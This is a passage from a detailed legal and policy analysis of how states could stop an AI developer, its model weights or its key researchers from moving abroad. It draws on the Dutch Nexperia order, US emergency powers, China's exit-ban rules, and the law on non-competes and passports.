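| China | Investment approval or filing, and an export licence for any restricted technology; possibly a security review |
| United States | No consent to the change of seat, but a licence for any controlled weights or technology |

Of these methods, a veto in general law is the most suitable for a company that has accepted nothing from the state. Congress could pass a law like Italy's for frontier AI developers. The government could then refuse to let an American-owned company move its seat abroad, a move that CFIUS could not review. Congress would have to decide what counts as leaving. A law that covered only the registered office would be easy to enforce but would not stop the researchers from moving abroad, while one that covered every overseas expansion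 could stop an American company from opening an ordinary office in London.

If a move is void, a court can restore the company's entry in the Delaware register or cancel a transfer of patents, but it cannot undo what Northmere's engineers taught people in London or be sure of recovering every copy of the weights. For know-how, the government therefore has to act before the transfer or rely on penalties severe enough to deter it.

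A state could also charge a company that never received a grant, most simply by taxing its departure. American tax law already reduces the benefit of moving only the legal seat. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent and the group has no substantial business in the new country, the United States generally continues to tax the parent as an American company. That would discourage Northmere from moving to save tax but not from moving to escape regulation. Israel's payment is a multiple of the grant, so that formula would not work for a company without one. A fixed sum might not stop a company with tens of billions of dollars in cash, which might pay almost any amount to leave.

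The government could instead attach a condition to something else Northmere wants. Nippon Steel received permission to buy, not public money, in return for the golden share. If Northmere sought a large foreign investor whose stake CFIUS could review, the committee might ask the company to promise not to move its headquarters or weights. Commerce could ask for a similar promise before granting an export licence for the London office. The commitments Lutnick listed when he lifted the controls on Anthropic's models did not include staying in the United States, but they show that officials can obtain lasting promises from an AI developer without giving it a grant.

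Public support could serve the same purpose if Northmere asked for federal land, a loan guarantee or a large government contract. The government can also buy shares, as the Defense Department did in America's leading rare-earth mining company. An ordinary minority stake would give the government votes but not necessarily a veto over a move, so it would have to negotiate a veto separately.

Northmere could refuse all these offers, but if it turned down a conditional export licence, its London staff would not have the controlled weights. A government without a general veto or the company's agreement might then use emergency powers, as the Dutch government did with the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025.

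## Emergency orders over a company's property, money and management

The Dutch government used a 1952 law to freeze changes at Nexperia. The US president can block transactions and freeze property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Taking ownership of a company is legally harder because the president generally needs authority from Congress and the government must pay the owners.

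### The Dutch order against Nexperia

Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and makes large numbers of basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. It grew out of Philips's semiconductor division. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Zhang Xuezheng, who controls Wingtech, became Nexperia's chief executive.

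On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, invoked the Goods Availability Act. The act lets ministers order the owners of goods to keep them available in preparation for an emergency, and no minister had used it since it came into force in 1952. Karremans told parliament he had serious indications that production capacity, money and intellectual property were moving improperly from Nexperia to a Chinese company that Zhang owned. Investment screening could not prevent this, because Nexperia had been Chinese-owned for years.

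The order prohibited changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for one year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Evertiq (2025) reported that the company needed government approval to relocate operations, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions. The order applied to all of Nexperia's subsidiaries, branches and offices, including those abroad. The minister could block or reverse company decisions, but normal production could continue, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

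The act does not mention a power to reverse company decisions and sets no criteria for using one. Taylor Wessing concludes that the minister seemed to have considerable discretion. But the vague wording gave the company grounds to challenge an order in court. Members of the lower house of parliament asked Karremans whether he had known in advance that the order might be hard to enforce without a judge's help (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

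The Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs had kept the order secret because it involved sensitive business information. He told parliament in the ministry's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that he made a public statement only after the order leaked on 12 October.

### The court removes the chief executive

Nexperia's chief legal officer had separately asked the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's division for company disputes, to suspend Zhang. The judges heard the request behind closed doors on 1 October, according to Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025).

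They found good reason to doubt that Zhang was running the company properly. Nexperia had ordered very large quantities of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from a struggling Chinese company in which Zhang had a stake. It had also broken promises to the Dutch government to change its management. Those promises concerned a new American rule that extended trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted company, which would have included Nexperia.

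The Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) denies that the government was involved in these measures. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* (February 2026) explains that the court did not expropriate the shares. They still belong to Yuching Holding, Wingtech's subsidiary, but Yuching no longer has a majority of the votes.

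The court appointed new managers at Nexperia who were willing to oppose its owner. The minister's power to forbid changes would not have achieved this alone.

### China's export ban and the chip shortage

China responded in October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Before the dispute, about 70% of the company's shipments came from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The plant assembles and tests chips made from wafers that came largely from Europe. Carmakers, which use Nexperia's chips widely, soon faced shortages.

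The Dutch and Chinese sides of the company then stopped cooperating. A few weeks after the Dutch order, headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, according to the Chinese state news site's *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (2026). John Chang, who runs Nexperia China, said his staff also lost access to data held at headquarters. As a result, the Dutch side had more wafers than it could finish, and the Chinese side had too few wafers for its capacity.

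A trade agreement between the United States and China helped to end the ban. China promised to let Nexperia's Chinese sites resume trade, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order, after 50 days in effect, as a "constructive step". An opposition member pointed out in the Tweede Kamer that less than a week before the suspension he had told The Guardian he would do it again. By March 2026 carmakers had found ways round the shortage, according to *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) by the law firm CMS.

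### What the order saved and what it cost

The court's measures stayed in force after the minister suspended his order. In late 2026 control of Nexperia was divided as follows:

| Part of Nexperia | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ownership of the shares | Yuching, Wingtech's subsidiary |
| Votes on all but one share | Court-appointed administrator |
| Management | Zhang still suspended; Stefan Tilger is interim chief executive |
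| Patents and trademarks | Registered to the Dutch company, but disputed in Chinese courts |
| European and South-East Asian operations | Run from the Netherlands |
| Five Chinese subsidiaries | Outside Dutch control since October 2025 |

Dutch intervention therefore kept the European plants and the registered intellectual property out of Zhang's control. The minister's contribution is hard to judge because the court acted within days of his order and its measures have lasted far longer. It is also unclear how much Zhang would have moved without the intervention. The court ordered an investigation in February 2026, but reports from such investigations are normally confidential.

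The order failed to secure control of the Chinese operations, although it formally covered them. The Dutch government could not send officials to Dongguan, while China could stop shipments there and protect local managers who ignored headquarters. Nexperia China says it has since built an almost entirely Chinese supply chain and shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months. *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (Digitimes, 2026) reports that the company now makes some products on larger wafers than before. These are Nexperia China's own figures, but if they are roughly right, the attempt to keep Nexperia's know-how in Europe helped to create a Chinese competitor.

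Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its revenue that year was $2.04 billion. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $389 million, about a quarter below the quarterly average for 2025. Wingtech fared worse, with revenue falling by 93% in the first nine months of 2026 and its shares losing more than 70% of their value between January and mid-November.

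The minister's order, the court's measures, the Chinese export ban and the decision to stop sending wafers all contributed to these losses. But China's reaction was foreseeable enough that a government planning a similar order should count such a reaction among the order's likely harms.

In July 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, tried to settle the dispute in Beijing, according to NL Times' *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes on trade visit to China* (2026). The lawsuits continued. Wingtech had sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan in May for 8 billion yuan and the return of control, and in August the court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) describes Nexperia's claim in the Netherlands and a Dutch injunction of 2 November. The injunction stops Nexperia China from relying in the European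 Union on a Chinese judgment that would limit Nexperia's patent and trademark rights.

On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims and allowed the court-appointed officials to look for investors. Fines for disobedience can reach €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech's claim that the officials proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders take control of the rest. The officials deny trying to divide Nexperia. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Each country's courts can enforce their rulings mainly against assets in their own territory, so the legal dispute may simply confirm Nexperia's split.

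### The American emergency powers act

The US president's broadest power over a departing company's property comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the legal basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president can then block, prohibit or undo dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. Trump used the act against ByteDance in August 2020.

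Congress does not have to approve the declaration. It can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it. Anyone who deliberately breaks an order under the act can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

To use this act, the president would have to identify a foreign threat, such as the danger that a foreign government would gain control of a powerful AI model. An American company's decision to leave would not be enough by itself. Redwood Research, whose essay relies partly on the act, notes that this condition has been interpreted broadly in the past. Courts have rarely questioned a president's judgement that an emergency exists.

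The requirement that a foreigner have an interest in the property could matter more. If all of a company's property is in the United States and no foreigner has an interest in it, the president cannot block it under the act. However, the foreigner does not need to own the property. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois. It reasoned that foreigners could have an interest in the assets as beneficiaries, even though the charity held legal title.

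If Northmere's directors decided to run the company from London, most of the practical steps would create a foreign interest:

| What Northmere does | Foreign interest the president could use |
|---|---|
| Votes in California to leave | None yet |
| Rents a British data centre | The landlord's interest in the lease and rent |
| Gives its patents or weights to a British parent company | The parent's interest in them |
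| Moves cash to a British bank | The bank's interest in the transfer |
| Copies weights to servers it owns in London | Possibly none, though it may need an export licence |
| Sends staff to London on ordinary flights | The act exempts transactions that are part of normal travel |

The president could therefore ban the transfers and payments needed for a move without freezing Northmere's whole business. Northmere's American bank would probably refuse the payments at once, because it would risk penalties too. A freeze on everything Northmere owned would be easier to challenge, since many of its American assets would have no obvious connection to a foreigner. The government might cite the company's foreign shareholders as the connection, but owning shares in a company is not the same as having an interest in each of its assets.

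### What the tariff ruling changes

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports, but the Court held that this did not include a power to tax them.

The ruling does not remove the power to block a transfer, which the act names expressly. But three of the six justices in the majority also reasoned that Congress must speak clearly when it gives a president powers of great economic importance. Northmere could argue that forbidding a leading AI developer to leave is such a power. The government would reply that the act already lets the president prohibit the "transfer" and "exportation" of property.

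The ruling would matter more if the president tried to charge companies for leaving. A fee based on the value of the weights or chips that Northmere moved abroad would look much like a tariff on exports, and the Constitution separately forbids taxes on exports. The president could ban a transfer under IEEPA, but could not safely use the act to charge a fee for allowing it. Israel charges such fees for transfers of know-how it has funded.

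### Are model weights informational materials?

The exemption for informational materials, which Legion cited against Commerce, comes from IEEPA. It bars both direct and indirect restrictions on importing or exporting these materials. Congress listed books, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds, and made the exemption apply regardless of format. In late 2020 federal judges used it to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok, because the app carried videos and other informational material between Americans and people abroad.

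A company could argue that model weights qualify on similar grounds. Weights are a file of numbers, and the statute's list includes CD-ROMs, which also store files. The list is open-ended, so the exemption could include AI models even if Congress did not foresee them. American courts have also treated some computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

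The government could answer that people read, watch or listen to the things on the list, whereas they run model weights to do work. A model that writes software or finds security flaws is arguably more like a machine than a book. The TikTok rulings protected the material that people shared through the app, not the export of its recommendation algorithm.

The exemption does not protect certain material controlled for export on national security grounds, and Treasury sanctions rules commonly exclude from it exports of software covered by the export regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule listed model weights generally, so its repeal helps the company. But Commerce could try to weaken the company's defence by placing export controls on a particular model before the president acted. Treasury rules also commonly exclude works that do not yet exist, so a contract to train Northmere's next model for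 a British parent would have little protection.

The government has the better argument about secret weights that a company transfers as a commercial asset. The exemption protects research papers much more clearly, and a court might be more sympathetic to weights that the company had already published. Even if Northmere won, it would gain only the right to send a file, and would still need chips and money abroad. It could argue that blocking payments for the file indirectly blocked the file itself, but that argument would hardly extend to payments for an entire data centre.

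### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to a year. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, but the powers it gives CFIUS are permanent.

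The president could use the act to delay a move. If the Pentagon gave Northmere a priority contract that required most of its American data centres, the company could not lawfully abandon that work to train models in London. But the contract would not stop its shareholders from changing its legal seat, or its researchers from starting a new project abroad with other computers. It is also unclear whether the act lets the government demand an AI model that a company does not already offer, or only more of what it sells. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in their dispute over military use of Claude, but then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

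The 1950 act also allowed the president to requisition property. That power expired in 1953, so the present act does not allow the president to take over an AI developer.

### Buying control by force

The Fifth Amendment lets the federal government take private property for public use, including land, patents and company shares, if it pays "just compensation". But the amendment does not itself authorise the president to take anything. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the seizure was unlawful because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it.

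Compensation for a whole frontier AI developer would be enormous. Anthropic sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes how the government might take control for much less.

To control an ordinary company, the government would need just over half of the voting shares. At Anthropic two shares would be enough, because control is separated from profits. One is the founders' special share, and the other lets a long-term benefit trust appoint a majority of the board. Neither carries a right to profits. If the government took both and paid their owners what they were worth, the price might be far below the company's value of $1.4 trillion. Even if a court valued control at 1% of the company, the government would owe $14 billion.

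Porcaro thinks the other shareholders might have a weak claim to compensation. They would keep their shares, and Anthropic had already warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests. But he expects them to sue, and a court might distrust a seizure designed to avoid paying for the business. Judges would also have little to guide them in valuing the two shares, which have no market price. American courts usually base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, which favours a low figure, but losing control of one of the world's most valuable companies is a substantial loss.

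A government that held these shares would not need an exit ban, because it could vote against a change of legal seat, appoint directors who wanted to stay and dismiss managers who planned to leave. It would also become responsible for running the company. Porcaro notes that engineers could flee, and the government might then own a developer that could no longer train a leading model.

### Why blocking a move is easier than taking ownership

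Congress has given the president power to block certain transactions and exports, but no comparable standing power to nationalise an AI developer. IEEPA allows confiscation only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or its nationals. Even then, the president can take only the property of foreigners involved in the attack or hostilities. To overturn an order under the act blocking its move, Northmere would have to persuade a court that the order went too far. But if the president tried to take the company without a new law, the government would have to explain why the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills did not apply.

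The government also usually pays nothing when it blocks a transfer. Courts have generally not treated a freeze under emergency powers as a taking of property, because the owner keeps legal title and may recover full use later. The Dutch court drew a similar distinction when it explained that Wingtech's subsidiary still owned Nexperia. The distinction becomes less convincing when a freeze outlasts the property's value. A steel mill may still be useful after two years, but an AI model could be obsolete, and Northmere could argue that the government had effectively taken the model.

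A ban on leaving gives the government much less control over a company than ownership would. The president could stop Northmere from transferring its weights and money to London, but could not use IEEPA to choose its chief executive or make it train another model in California. Neither a ban nor a seizure would require its researchers to stay in their jobs.

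## Restrictions on the travel and employment of key staff

To keep tacit knowledge in the country, a government has to restrict the people who have it. Until 1824, Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating. China can now bar citizens from leaving if they break its technology export rules, and it reportedly makes some AI specialists ask permission before travelling abroad. South Korea and Taiwan have milder rules for people who work on their most valuable technologies. The United States can stop some foreign nationals from leaving but has no similar rule for its own citizens. Companies can also restrict their staff by contract, but California, where most leading American AI developers have their headquarters, does not let employers stop an engineer from joining a competitor.

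### China's Order No. 841

Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 841 in July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Most of its 19 articles concern travel safety, visas and the agencies that help people obtain travel documents. Article 4 allows the government to bar Chinese citizens from leaving in three situations, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026):

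| What the citizen did | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Broke the law abroad and endangered national security or interests | A central government department or the person's home province | Six months to three years from the person's return |
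| Broke export-control, technology-transfer or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central department | No fixed term |

The ban for technology offences requires an actual breach of the rules but only a possible danger. Unlike the ban for travel fraud, it does not require officials to have punished the person first, so the department that imposes it can apparently decide for itself whether a breach occurred. A researcher who sent restricted source code to a foreign company without a licence would clearly qualify. An engineer who explained a restricted process to colleagues at a foreign subsidiary might also qualify, because China's outbound investment rules count cross-border technical guidance as a way of exporting technology.

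The department must notify the immigration authorities, who enforce the ban. It must also tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to challenge it. But it need not tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or similar matters. Officials could use this exception often, since many technology cases will involve national security. A person who was not notified might learn of the ban only at the airport, where immigration officers pass on the contents of the department's notice. A ban with no end date and no stated reasons would be very hard to contest.

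Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say that officials may not bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. Article 4 supports this reading because it requires a breach. They still advise technology companies to check what employees know before they travel, and to consider whether a conversation, remote access to a system or a portable device could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They recommend particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a competitor abroad.

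However, an older power, in Article 12(5) of China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, does not require a breach. It bars a citizen from leaving if a central government department decides that the departure may endanger national security or interests. Order No. 841 adds a more specific reason for a ban and a duty to give notice, but leaves this broader power in place. An engineer who has followed every technology rule therefore cannot be banned for technology offences under Article 4, but could still be stopped from leaving under Article 12(5).

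Article 4 does not apply to foreigners, but the same law lets China stop them from leaving for other reasons, for instance if they are suspects in a criminal case or a court has barred them from leaving because of an unresolved civil dispute.

China's internet regulator said the new rules targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials can define security offences vaguely and change the definition easily. Chong said outsiders would learn how China uses the rules only once there were cases.

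### Reported travel approvals for AI specialists

Journalists have reported restrictions that go further than Order No. 841. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. Its unnamed sources said those affected included founders, researchers and executives, and that officials were choosing them for their importance to the country, not just for their seniority or employer. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry had answered Bloomberg's questions.

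China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, whose employers often hold their passports. According to Bloomberg, some AI engineers at private companies already had to report their travel plans but did not always need approval. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says companies have also been asking senior researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek.

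In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval even for short trips, according to Newtalk's *Beijing expands exit restrictions on technology talent* (2026). The measure was not a complete ban on travel, and it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone under restriction. Bloomberg's sources said Beijing planned to expand the list of people over time, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua. Restricting families makes it harder for a researcher to emigrate by going on a business trip and having the family follow later.

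The order and the reported practice differ as follows:

| | Article 4 on technology | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Citizens who have broken technology rules | AI specialists whom officials consider important, and some relatives |
| What it does | Bars the person from leaving | Requires approval before a trip |
| When it began | 15 September 2026 | By May 2026 |
| Evidence | The published text | Unnamed sources, mostly through Bloomberg |

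Order No. 841 cannot have been the original legal basis for the reported approvals, because they began months before it took effect. Article 4 would not justify them now either, unless the specialists and their relatives had all broken technology rules. The older power over departures that may endanger national security or interests is a more likely basis. But if officials just tell an employer to hold someone's passport, the employee may have no formal decision to challenge.

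Song and Guan write that a public official's failure to follow an employer's travel-approval procedure is generally an internal matter, and that border officers can enforce a restriction only if a competent authority has formally imposed it. If the same applies to private companies, an AI engineer whose employer refuses a trip is not under an exit ban, but still cannot go without a passport.

China has also used formal bans, reportedly barring two of Manus's founders from leaving the country while it investigated the company's sale to Meta.

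Bloomberg suggests the travel restrictions could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and could lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. A young engineer who expects to need permission to leave after becoming important has a reason to go before then. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that Australia and its Western partners should try to keep researchers through better funding and carefully designed research-security rules rather than copy China's controls.

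### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's *Act on Special Measures* (2022) relies mainly on agreements with the people who know a technology. A company that holds a designated "strategic technology" can ask the industry minister to designate consenting employees as specialists. It can then sign contracts that restrict their moves to foreign competitors for a set period and require them to tell the company about their next job. If the company fears a leak, it can also ask the government for a specialist's travel records.

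South Korea's industry ministry planned to list key engineers in 12 sectors, according to KED Global's *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* (2022). The list could include foreigners working in the country. Companies were reluctant to submit names because they treat lists of their best engineers as trade secrets and feared that registering employees would look like treating them as potential criminals. Engineers objected to the government collecting information about their holidays.

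Requiring consent protects privacy but weakens the system, because an engineer who already hopes to work for a foreign competitor can refuse the designation. Travel records may help an investigation, but they do not prevent travel. Shin & Kim list chips, displays, batteries, biotechnology, robotics and defence among the fields with strategic technologies, so the system covers robotics and AI hardware more clearly than the training of AI models.

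South Korean companies can also enforce ordinary employment contracts in court. In February 2024 a Seoul court barred a former researcher at SK Hynix, which makes memory chips for AI processors, from working for its American competitor Micron. The researcher had resigned in July 2022 and had agreed not to join a competitor for two years, so only about five months of that period remained when the court ruled. The amendments proposed in 2025 also included penalties for intermediaries who introduce or solicit leaks of core technology, according to Bloominglobal.

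Taiwan's law on relations with mainland China comes closer to an exit ban, but only for one destination. Since Taiwan amended the law in 2022, people who work on "national core key technologies" with government funding above a set level have needed official approval to visit the mainland. They still need it for three years after they leave the work. Anyone who goes without approval risks a fine of 2 million to 10 million Taiwan dollars (about $60,000 to $320,000). The first official list of these technologies, published in December 2023, included processes for making chips at 14 nanometres or smaller.

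Taiwan's rule does not cover a chipmaker's engineers when their project has no government funding, even if the work is extremely valuable. Engineers it does cover can fly to California without asking permission. The rule therefore reflects Taiwan's particular concern about China, and would do little to stop a company's staff from following the company to the United States or Britain.

### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

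A non-compete clause is a promise in an employment contract not to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving the job. It does not forbid travel, but it can make a move abroad pointless for someone who wants to continue the same work.

California law voids non-compete clauses for almost all employees. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to make an exception even for narrow restrictions. Since January 2024, California has treated the clauses as unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them. Other states are more permissive. A 2025 Florida law, for example, allows non-competes of up to four years for some highly paid staff.

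Northmere therefore cannot use a non-compete clause to stop a researcher in San Francisco from joining a competitor on the same street or in London. It can still sue former employees who take or use its trade secrets. But under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court may not bar someone from taking a job. Any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence that the person may misuse secrets, not merely on what the person knows. California courts have also rejected the argument that a new job would inevitably lead an employee to disclose a former employer's secrets.

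English courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest, such as confidential information. These clauses usually last six to twelve months for senior staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used clauses of up to a year for some of its AI staff in Britain, and paid them during that time. Much of what AI researchers know may be outdated after a year away. In November 2025 the British government published options for limiting or banning non-compete clauses.

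A DeepMind researcher with a one-year noncompete clause could move to California and start work for a competitor. California's courts would be unlikely to enforce the clause, but an English court could order the researcher to pay damages and might enforce the order against property in Britain. The researcher might prefer to wait out the year, especially on full pay.

Contracts are much less useful to a government that wants to keep a whole company from leaving. The employer decides whether to enforce a non-compete clause, so if Google moved DeepMind's work to California, it could release its British staff from their clauses or employ them there itself. A stricter Californian law would help Northmere stop its researchers from joining competitors, but it would not prevent the company from taking them to London.

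### Who the United States can stop from leaving

American immigration law lets the president set conditions on the departure of foreign nationals. The rules, in part 215 of title 8 of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbid them to leave if doing so would harm American interests. Those barred include people likely to disclose national defence information to someone unauthorised, and people whose "technical or scientific training and knowledge" an enemy or potential enemy might use to defeat American or allied military operations.

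An official who has reason to believe that someone falls into one of these categories must prevent the departure with a written temporary order. The order becomes final after 15 days unless the person asks for a hearing. The rules also apply to permanent residents, who are exempt from the deemed-export rule. The rules could therefore cover up to 400 of Northmere's 2,600 employees in the United States, but not the 2,200 who are American citizens.

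The rules can apply to an engineer who carries no documents and has broken no law. But the government would have to connect the engineer's knowledge to a military threat, and the fear that an American company would lose its lead is not enough. The connection would be easier to show if the engineer were going to work for a Chinese military laboratory than for a commercial AI developer in London.

The best-known American case is that of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 he lost his security clearance over alleged links to the Communist Party and decided to return to China. Customs officials seized his papers, and immigration officials detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but forbade him to leave, partly in the hope that his military knowledge would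 become outdated.

Qian had to remain in Los Angeles County for much of the next five years. Officials kept him away from secret work, but he continued to learn, teach and do research, and in 1954 he published *Engineering Cybernetics*, an influential book on automatic control. The United States let him go in 1955, during talks with China about American prisoners there, and he became a leader of China's missile programme.

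For American citizens, the government would have to use their passports. A citizen generally needs a valid passport to leave the country, so refusing or revoking one can have much the same effect as an exit ban. Four Supreme Court cases set the limits:

| Case | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) | Refused a passport to an artist who would not answer questions about Communist membership | Congress had not authorised refusal on this basis |
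| *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964) | Applied a law that denied passports to members of Communist organisations | The law was unconstitutional because it covered too many people |
| *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965) | Refused to approve a passport for travel to Cuba | The restriction was lawful |
| *Haig v. Agee* (1981) | Revoked the passport of a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents | The revocation was lawful |

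In *Kent* the Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects the freedom to travel, but in *Agee* it allowed the government to revoke passports on national security grounds. Congress had not expressly authorised this, but the Court inferred its approval, partly because Congress had long known of the policy and had not changed it. Under current State Department rules, the government can refuse or revoke a passport if a person's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy.

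The secretary of state might try to apply this to an American AI researcher who planned to join a foreign developer, but ordinary research for a British company is very different from what Agee did. He had announced a campaign to expose intelligence officers and carried it out, and the government linked his disclosures to violence against them. A policy of revoking the passports of all senior AI researchers would also resemble the law in *Aptheker*, because it would restrict people for belonging to a group without considering what each intended to do.

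The government could still let an American engineer leave but make working abroad legally risky, by placing export controls on the training methods the engineer might explain to foreign colleagues. But it would then have to discover and prove that the engineer had explained them without a license.

### The right to leave a country

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A government may restrict this right only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The restriction must also respect the other rights in the treaty.

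In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained that a restriction must be able to achieve its purpose, be the least intrusive way of doing so, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. It said that a state would fail this test if it stopped people from leaving "merely on the ground" that they held state secrets. The government has to show why a particular person's departure is dangerous and why a milder measure, such as a duty of secrecy, would not be enough.

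An exit ban that protects an industry is harder to justify than one that protects military secrets, because the treaty does not list economic competitiveness among the permitted reasons. China's order refers to "industrial" as well as technological security. A ban that only protected a Chinese company's market share would fall outside the list, though the government would probably say the industry was important to national security. A ban with no end date and no stated reasons would also be hard to reconcile with the committee's test.

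The treaty's legal force varies by country. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, but declared that its courts could not apply the main articles without further legislation. Britain and South Korea have ratified it, and Taiwan, which is not a UN member, has adopted it into domestic law.

The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar right in cases against Russia, whose law restricted travel by people with access to state secrets. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the applicant had resigned from a state rocket design bureau in 1996. When he later asked for a passport to visit his sick father in Germany, officials refused because of his earlier access to secrets. The restriction lasted until 2001. The Court found a violation, noting that he could have passed on what he knew in many ways without going abroad.

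The Court reached the same result in *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), in which a retired officer who had worked at the Baikonur space-launch site could not go abroad for five years. It found further violations in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* in 2018. Russia had promised to end these travel restrictions when it joined the Council of Europe in 1996, and most other members had no comparable restrictions. Russia left the European Convention system in 2022. Britain remains in it but has never ratified the protocol that contains the right to leave, so a British engineer would have to rely on other law.

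### An engineer who carries no file

Consider an engineer who knows how to rescue a very large training run when it starts to fail. The method is secret, and the engineer's employer has never fully written it down. The engineer resigns, returns the company laptop, copies nothing and books a flight to join a competitor abroad. Whether the authorities can stop the flight depends on where the engineer works and, in the United States, on nationality:

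| Engineer | Can the authorities stop the flight? |
|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in China | Under Article 4, only after a breach; under the older power or the reported approvals, possibly without one |
| Employee in South Korea | Not under the rules on specialists |
| Employee in Taiwan | Only if the flight is to mainland China and the work is on the official list with enough government funding |
| Foreign national in the United States | Only if the departure fits a listed category, such as a military threat |
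| American citizen in the United States | Generally not, unless the State Department can justify revoking the passport |

In China, the engineer does not export the method just by remembering it, but explaining it to the new employer in a video interview before the flight could count as an export. If the export catalogue restricted the method, officials might treat the interview as an unlicensed transfer and impose a ban under Article 4. Otherwise, they would have to find another breach or use the broader power. The October 2026 draft of the catalogue concentrates on AI models, agents and some hardware, so it may not cover every training method.

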